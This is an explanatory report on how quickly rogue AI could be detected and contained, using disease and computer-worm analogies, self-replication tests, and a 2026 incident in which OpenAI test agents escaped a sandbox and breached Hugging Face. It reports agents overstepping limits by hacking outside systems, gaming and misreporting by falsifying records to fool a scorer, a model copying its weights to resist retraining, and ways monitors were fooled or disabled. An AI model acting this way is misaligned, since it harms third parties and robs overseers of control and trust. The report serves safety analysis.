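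Vaccinators also need access to every territory. Smallpox teams had to work through a civil war in Ethiopia, and officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they became epidemics. Henderson thought any of several obstacles could have stopped the campaign. By 2013, it was the only success among seven attempts at global eradication. *Polio vaccination activities in conflict-affected areas* describes intermittent vaccination bans and attacks on health workers in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries where wild polio is endemic. KabulNow's *Polio Continues to Spread in Afghanistan, Southern Provinces Hardest Hit, WHO Warns* (2026) reports that the WHO warned of intense transmission in southern Afghanistan, where authorities restrict house-to-house vaccination.

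Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. *A Risk Management Approach to Global Pandemics of Infectious Disease* counts a dozen missed deadlines since then, and in 2024 the WHO moved the target to 2027. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone. Annual cases have fallen from about 350,000 to a few dozen, but they rose in 2026. Afghanistan had 50 cases by early November (Herriman, 2026, *Polio*), compared with 21 in all of 2025 (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*). Pakistan had 11 by the start of December (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*).

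If there are 150 silent infections for each case of paralysis, those 61 cases would mean more than 9,000 infections. Pakistan therefore has to vaccinate far more widely than its case count suggests. Its third nationwide campaign of the year, due in December, aims to reach more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Defenders can reduce a threat by more than 99.9%, as they have with polio, and still have to keep working against it.

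### Four computer outbreaks

Computer outbreaks resemble rogue AI more closely than disease outbreaks do, because they spread over the same networks a rogue AI would use and some had authors who reacted to what defenders did.

| Outbreak | Speed | Detection | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 machines, mostly overnight | Within hours | University programmers shared fixes within about 12 hours | Nothing lasting |
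| Slammer, 2003 | 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Within minutes, from the flood of traffic | Many sites had filters within an hour | Stray copies more than a decade later |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Millions of machines within months | Soon after release | An industry coalition blocked its instructions | About a million infected machines after six years |
| Emotet, from 2014 | Spread by email for years | Known from 2014 | Police from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021 | Operators who rebuilt it by November |

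Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first of these worms on the evening of 2 November 1988. It often infected the same machine repeatedly, slowing it so badly that staff noticed. Programmers at several universities captured copies and worked out how to stop the worm. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, but this cut them off from emails that explained the fix. One anonymous message with instructions took more than a day to arrive. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a permanent response centre, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, so that the next response would not depend on volunteers finding one another.

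Such a centre could do little about Slammer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed 10 hours to infect as many. Slammer slowed down only because its own traffic clogged the networks.

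Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a network port (a numbered channel for a particular kind of traffic) that few essential services needed. But the first filters came long after it had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so they reduced congestion without limiting the spread. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak, and only installing it could have protected those machines in time.

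Slammer carried no destructive instructions and stayed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it. An unpatched machine could be infected again. Moore and colleagues warn that a subtler worm could have stopped sending traffic after 10 minutes and stayed hidden on 75,000 machines. Investigators might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

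Conficker spread more slowly, and defenders found a weak point in its design. Each day, infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Microsoft and other companies formed a coalition that worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. Its creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under the domains of more than 100 countries, so the coalition needed help from registries worldwide. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, and in April 2009 the creators used this to install spam software and fake antivirus programs.

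The coalition never closed that route completely, but the worm's authors did little more with the network. The owners of the infected machines were much harder to deal with than the registries. Many did not know their machines were infected, and they had no reason to fix a machine that seemed to work.

Police went further against Emotet, a network of hijacked computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, they took over its servers, redirected the infected machines to police servers, and soon sent them an update timed to remove the program on 25 April. This came close to eradicating the running copies. But some of the people behind Emotet were still free and had its code. In November, they used another criminal network, TrickBot, to install a new version on computers it had already infected.

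### What made containment work

Defenders contained Conficker and disrupted Emotet by controlling something that all the copies relied on, working through a few hundred registries and servers without visiting millions of infected machines. A rogue AI that sent every request to its developer's computers would have the same weakness. If the AI had a copy of its own weights, defenders would instead have to look for something else that all the copies needed, such as a cloud company or a payment service.

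Smallpox had no such central point, so health workers had to find every outbreak, but the disease caused a visible rash that helped them do so. Polio has no central point either, and most infections cause no visible symptoms. A rogue AI that avoided attention, had its own weights and used many separate suppliers would resemble polio more than smallpox.

Eradication failed for a different reason in each case. Conficker survived because too many computer owners had to act, and polio survived because teams could not find or reach every infection. Emotet came back because its makers could rebuild it, and someone who had deliberately launched a rogue AI from an open-weight model could also start again.

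In four of the six cases, something remained that could spread again. For Slammer, Conficker and polio, the harm stayed far below its peak, so containment without eradication was good enough by that standard. But polio still paralyses children, and containment lasted only because people kept vaccinating, filtering network traffic and replacing old computers. Emotet, the fourth case, became a serious threat again within the year. Six well-known cases cannot give a reliable success rate, but they show that defenders can often keep the harm from an infection low without eradicating it.

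### A leftover that can plan

The million machines that still carried Conficker were tolerable because they never received further instructions. People had done the worm's planning, including the switch from 250 addresses to 50,000. A running copy of a rogue AI would be able to do this planning itself, so it could look for an opportunity to start a new outbreak instead of depending on luck as a leftover virus does.

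It would also be harder to know when the search was over. Henderson and Klepac note that wild polio once circulated in Sudan for up to five years undetected, despite surveillance. Several years without a detection would be even weaker evidence that a deceptive AI was gone, because the AI, unlike the virus, would be trying to hide.

One reply is that a surviving copy without computing power can do little. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a copy survives on an ordinary computer with far too little memory to hold them, the computer may have to read all the weights from its disk to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At 5 gigabytes a second, this takes 200 seconds, or about 430 tokens a day. A plan that takes 10,000 tokens to reason through would take 23 days. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If the share were 5%, the plan would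 take a little over a day, which is still far too slow for hacking computers or managing thousands of copies.

The same file size limits how fast copies can spread. Slammer fitted into 404 bytes, whereas a terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, or about 13 minutes over a data-centre link at 10 gigabits a second. A rogue AI that has to send its weights to each new machine therefore cannot spread as fast as Slammer, but malicious instructions that pass between agents already running are short enough to spread much faster than the weights.

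A hidden copy would also fall behind. If the length of tasks that agents can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, as METR estimates, a copy that hid for a year would face defenders whose agents could handle tasks eight times as long. It could catch up only by improving itself or obtaining a newer model, and both usually require computing power.

This reply is convincing for a copy on a forgotten laptop. It is weaker for a smaller model that needs only one good chip, and weaker still if the copy can persuade or pay someone to rent servers for it. Emotet returned because its operators had kept the code and found another network to install it. Defenders deciding whether to tolerate a leftover AI would therefore need to know how many copies remained, how much computing power it could still get, and who might help it.

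## Tests of whether AI systems can copy and sustain themselves

Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. A rogue AI without human helpers would have to break into a suitable computer or pay for one, move its weights there, start them running and keep them running while defenders tried to stop it. Researchers have tested parts of this process since at least 2023. AI systems have quickly become better at copying themselves, but there is much less evidence on whether the copies could last.

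### From separate skills to whole copies

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that agents built on open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50% of trials with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and 90% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in the team's later work, an agent built on the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time. That agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to and did not have to break in or find money, so the copying was routine computer administration.

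In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and remaining on those computers. The five leading models that the institute tested could rent cloud computers and take weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial companies require and with setting up copies that would last.

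One of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. But a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model needs only a 7% chance of success on each to reach 50%. That success rate is enough for a rogue system if failures have no consequences, but not if the first failure alerts someone.

AISI ran the tasks in a sandbox, mostly with simulated payment companies and cloud providers, and never asked a model to carry out the whole process. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail when it has to combine them.

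Scores then rose quickly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would get through all four 13% of the time.

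AISI's more recent trend figures are about hacking, which matters here because a system that can break into computers does not need to rent them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate three months earlier. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the older rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

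### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, describes a test that combined hacking and copying. In each run, an agent had to break into another computer, install an open-weight model there and start it. The run succeeded if the new copy responded to requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
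|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. Only 36 runs were not refusals, so the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, but chance cannot explain a rise from 6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

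The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' computers. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a weaker model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. The Qwen models did copy their own weights.

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. The higher figures are more relevant to a rogue AI, since a system trying to spread would not refuse, and a criminal can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Refusals were also erratic, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

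Most models were better at breaking in than at copying. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced only six working copies. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64% of such runs and produced a copy in 19%. The researchers attributed many of the later failures to agents running out of working memory or time. Better software around the model might fix both problems.

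The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against a second target and, leaving out refusals, in 6 of 94 against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread in a three-step chain from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

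The researchers gave the agents a lot of help. They told each agent which machine to attack and instructed it to break in and copy itself. Every target had a suitable chip, stored login details and one flaw that was easy to exploit, and none had the defences a company would normally use. The researchers did not test whether agents could find powerful machines that are also easy to break into, which they expect would be the main obstacle on the real internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look far less alarming on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

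### Spreading through networks and small devices

Guan and colleagues built a worm that had to find its own way through a network. They released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with security flaws that are common in real companies. On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or about 62% of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training.

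Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every day and a half, much slower than Palisade's chain. The worm probably spread faster at first, when more targets were left. But nobody was defending the network, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so their results show how far such a worm can spread when nobody tries to stop it.

The newest tests use much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports work at Anthropic on devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and stronger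 models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replication on household devices may follow soon after. They think a population of AIs copying itself across these devices might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would grow a thousandfold in a month, so defenders would have weeks to notice it. But they would then have to remove it from a great many privately owned devices, as they did with Conficker. They would also lose much of the advantage they have when a rogue AI needs scarce data-centre chips.

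### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In most of these tests, researchers told the system to replicate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) instead gave agents a reason to copy themselves without mentioning copying. Each agent had to keep an online service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down the service's running copies, including the agent itself. The team tested 21 model versions, none newer than May 2025.

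Eighteen of the 21 models started extra copies at least some of the time, but most kept adding them to the same group that the process was shutting down. Only seven set up a separate group that the process did not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which would fit ten runs per model. With so few runs, the order of the top three may be due to chance.

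Some agents also made far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of runs but escaped the shutdowns in only 20%. Copying on that scale uses a lot of computing power, which would make a rogue system easier to notice.

The agents in this test had permission to start copies, and every copy stayed on the same group of computers, which an operator could switch off. The agents were also keeping the service running, as the researchers had asked. The test shows that some agents will copy themselves when it helps with an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that they care about their own survival.

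*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment on Claude 3 Opus that provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But the researchers had created the conflict and the opportunity. By December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

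### Lasting against people who are looking

METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest to testing whether a rogue deployment could survive. METR concluded that the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one in early 2026. It also concluded that they could not hide one of significant size from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

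Agents often cheat on very hard tasks, so their most likely motive for taking extra computing power is to finish a task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a foothold with only enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue AI to test how well a company would notice one. He fooled or disabled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, as they can read much of an AI agent's reasoning. Rein thought a rogue agent might get away with any single action, but would need to take so many to achieve anything that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most. Staff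 could then undo most of the damage.

The agents were much worse than Rein at evading monitoring. He wrote 32 plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, half of which would work, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which ones would. According to 80,000 Hours, agents also made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that drew attention to them.

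The estimate of "days, or weeks at most" is one expert's judgement about one company, and nobody measured how long detection took. The estimate also depends on monitors being able to follow what agents are thinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting more difficult with frontier models.

A rogue system running outside its developer's computers would also have to pay for computers or steal them. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. 80,000 Hours reports that it earned nothing in any of four runs. But a system that starts with some money could run for a while without an income. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so $5,000 would run one copy for three and a half to seven months. The same money would run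 100 copies for only one or two days, so a system that rents its computers would have to earn or steal more to grow.

### What the tests imply for the response window

Palisade's chain gives a rough idea of how quickly a population of AI copies could start to grow. Against the third target, copies succeeded about 6% of the time. To average more than one new copy, each copy would have to make at least 16 attempts before someone stopped it, which would take 16 hours at an hour per attempt. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder. If there were enough equally easy targets, the population would be growing long before a typical victim noticed.

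If real defences instead cut the success rate to a tenth of that, each copy would need about 157 attempts, which would take six and a half days. Every failed attempt would be another chance for someone to notice. Defenders who detected the intruder within two days would keep the reproduction number well below 1, but those who took the usual 10 days would not.

Defenders cannot assume that copying will be slow. The time they have to respond depends on how many poorly defended machines a system can find and how soon the owners notice, and none of these tests measured either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it considers point in opposite directions. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its rating does not account for the 2026 results.

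Developers also now have less reason to run such tests. By May 2026, Anthropic had dropped replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer made releases depend on it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under real conditions. They cannot, for example, release a replicating agent on the internet to see how long it lasts. Accidents provide some of the missing evidence. One occurred during AISI's testing in July 2026, and staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

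## The 2026 incidents: how long detection and shutdown took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timelines that both companies later published, accurate to the minute in places, show unusually clearly how long detection and shutdown can take. The alert that led OpenAI to shut the agents down came eight days after they first got into Hugging Face, and 68 days after agents at OpenAI had begun leaving each other messages that the company never meant them to exchange.

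The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find security flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and came to think that Hugging Face might hold answers or clues to how the test was scored.

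| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, one OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal software service; staff find signs of a break-in and take it offline |
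| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the test at 17:37 |
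| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version it had missed |

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and they took it offline the same day.

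The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had seen it twice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

In June, the alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the service, and staff correctly identified the test that was causing it. They then decided to let the test run. In terms of the response inequality, the time to detect was short and the failure was in the decision, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

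The July repair failed in a different way. Staff blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, through flaws nobody had known about. They also set up a new message board. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and it believes that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Deleting the messages did not remove that habit from the model's weights. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early applies here, even though OpenAI did not yet realise it had anything to contain.

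### How long detection took

The figure of 68 days depends on treating the first message as the start of the rogue activity. Other starting points are at least as reasonable:

| Starting point | Days until the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|
| Agents leave their first file on the software service (20 April) | 90 |
| First message to other agents (12 May) | 68 |
| First internet access through the service (26 May) | 54 |
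| Administrator access to the service (26 June) | 23 |
| Return to the internet after the rebuild (8 July) | 11 |
| First break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | 8 |

The note of 12 May was only a request for a file, and the agent used access that OpenAI had given it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were different from those writing notes in May. The longer figures therefore measure how long a bad pattern can develop before the right people recognise it. The eight-day figure is the better guide to how quickly a developer might notice that its agents are attacking someone else.

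Earlier in the year, METR's David Rein had estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most. OpenAI's time would fit that estimate if counted from the agents' return to the internet (11 days), but not if counted from their first access (54 days).

### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their network access. Staff therefore probably noticed the intrusion that Monday, between 43 and 58 hours after it began.

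That was too late to stop the intrusion from spreading. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on Saturday, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Someone would have had to respond that night to interrupt them.

Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own account, nobody connected the signals or gave them high enough priority. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually linked them. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

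The investigation was delayed again when staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

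Even then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

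Identifying the source took about a week after Hugging Face's detection and required evidence from both companies. If an AI had escaped with its own weights and was running on rented computers, there might be no developer with the rest of the evidence.

### How long the attack lasted and how large it was

Accounts of the attack's length differ because they cover different activity. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. The agents were inside Hugging Face for only the last two and a half of those days. The incident lasted longer for OpenAI, because agents were still breaking into its research network on 19 July.

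Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. They were spread unevenly over the five days:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

About 28% of the actions took place before 11 July, so the total includes activity outside Hugging Face. Saturday alone accounted for 44%. Defenders who judged the threat by Friday's light activity would have badly underestimated Saturday's pace.

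OpenAI's records showed that many agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, which had described its attacker as a single autonomous agent system. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended each agent to work in isolation.

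The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze's summary, they also gained access to five datasets of test solutions, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' models or datasets. The harm was modest mainly because the agents were trying to get a passing score. They had enough access to do much more harm before anyone reacted.

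### What stopped the agents

The attack began to slow before either company responded. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why so many runs ended at once, but they think this and the lack of useful results explain the drop in activity against Hugging Face. The remaining agents kept taking credentials and source code until Hugging Face cut them off the next day.

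Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents carried on at OpenAI, where they turned to the company's internal network. Cutting off earlier agents had not removed the signing key and program code they left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found both and used them to regain administrator access to the software service.

OpenAI's responders had limited time to stop the agents, though they may not have known it. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59, they took control of an underlying machine. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents turned off any monitoring, but during those hours they came closer to controlling it. That control could have ended the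 staff's chance to respond.

Stopping the runs stopped the agents because the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. The agents had installed small programs on Hugging Face's machines, but those programs only carried out instructions and sent back results. OpenAI describes stolen credentials, code and data, but no copy of a model's weights leaving the company. OpenAI also did not need anyone else's permission, and ending an internal test did not interrupt any customer's service.

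If the agents had copied their weights to outside machines, stopping the test would have ended only the original runs. Palisade's three-step chain of copies took less than half the time OpenAI needed to begin its shutdown, though Palisade used easy targets and a much smaller model. So a delay of a few hours, which did little harm in July, could matter a great deal in another case.

Completing the shutdown took much longer than starting it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the research model and its close relatives, and it locked away their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version. OpenAI needed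 ten days to find every running version of the model, even though it was searching its own computers, where it had full records and full authority.

### OpenAI's new alarm and pause rule

OpenAI has since changed how it decides whether to stop a test. A second AI system now reads the agents' reasoning and actions, looking for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training by trial and error, and all testing, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The procedure then has several steps:

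1. The monitor notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after it finds something worrying.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people on call may end the experiment themselves.
3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

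The third step requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also defining who may pause or isolate a system and who may approve restarting it. It is building tools that can halt every test of a given kind across the company.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that this monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had ample time to respond. A page at 04:38 on 10 July, exactly 24 hours before the first secrets leaked, would have led to a pause by 05:08, more than four hours before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials used in the attack, at 09:41. Even if staff had taken as long as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the test more than 18 hours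 before the break-in.

The claim is plausible, because the agents made little effort to hide what they were thinking. Several wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some called it unethical. OpenAI already used monitors of this kind on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident, then judged it on the same incident. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had never seen. The rate of false alarms matters too. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 20,000 agents, staff would have 20 false alarms to review, and might soon be tempted to dismiss them quickly. METR and Redwood's investigators did not check OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the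 scope of their work.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found some successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. A system trying to evade its human overseers would be a harder test of the same monitor.

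There is some reason to worry about that harder test, because an alarm that pages staff within 30 minutes doesn't help if an agent can switch it off first. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, for the Associated Press, that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

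Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

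### Two shorter cases

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that the UK AI Security Institute's accident in July was separate from the Hugging Face attack. The institute's staff acted several times faster than OpenAI's did on 19 July. But the hour they took excludes any time before they discovered the accident, so it does not by itself show that the institute responded faster overall.

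In an earlier case, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent it was training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged the traffic, but the team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. It identified the agent only after matching the alert times with the training records. As at OpenAI in July, the alarm came from ordinary security software, which could detect unusual network activity but could not identify an AI as the cause.

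### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and takes it as evidence that today's models could cause a loss of control. Security specialists have put more emphasis on familiar security problems. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the attack as a major failure of routine security. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let all of them reach one shared service connected to the network, even though sandbox designers have assumed for decades that attackers will eventually break out. The SANS Internet Storm Center, in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, also considers the lessons old, such as limiting what each account can do, but sees the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

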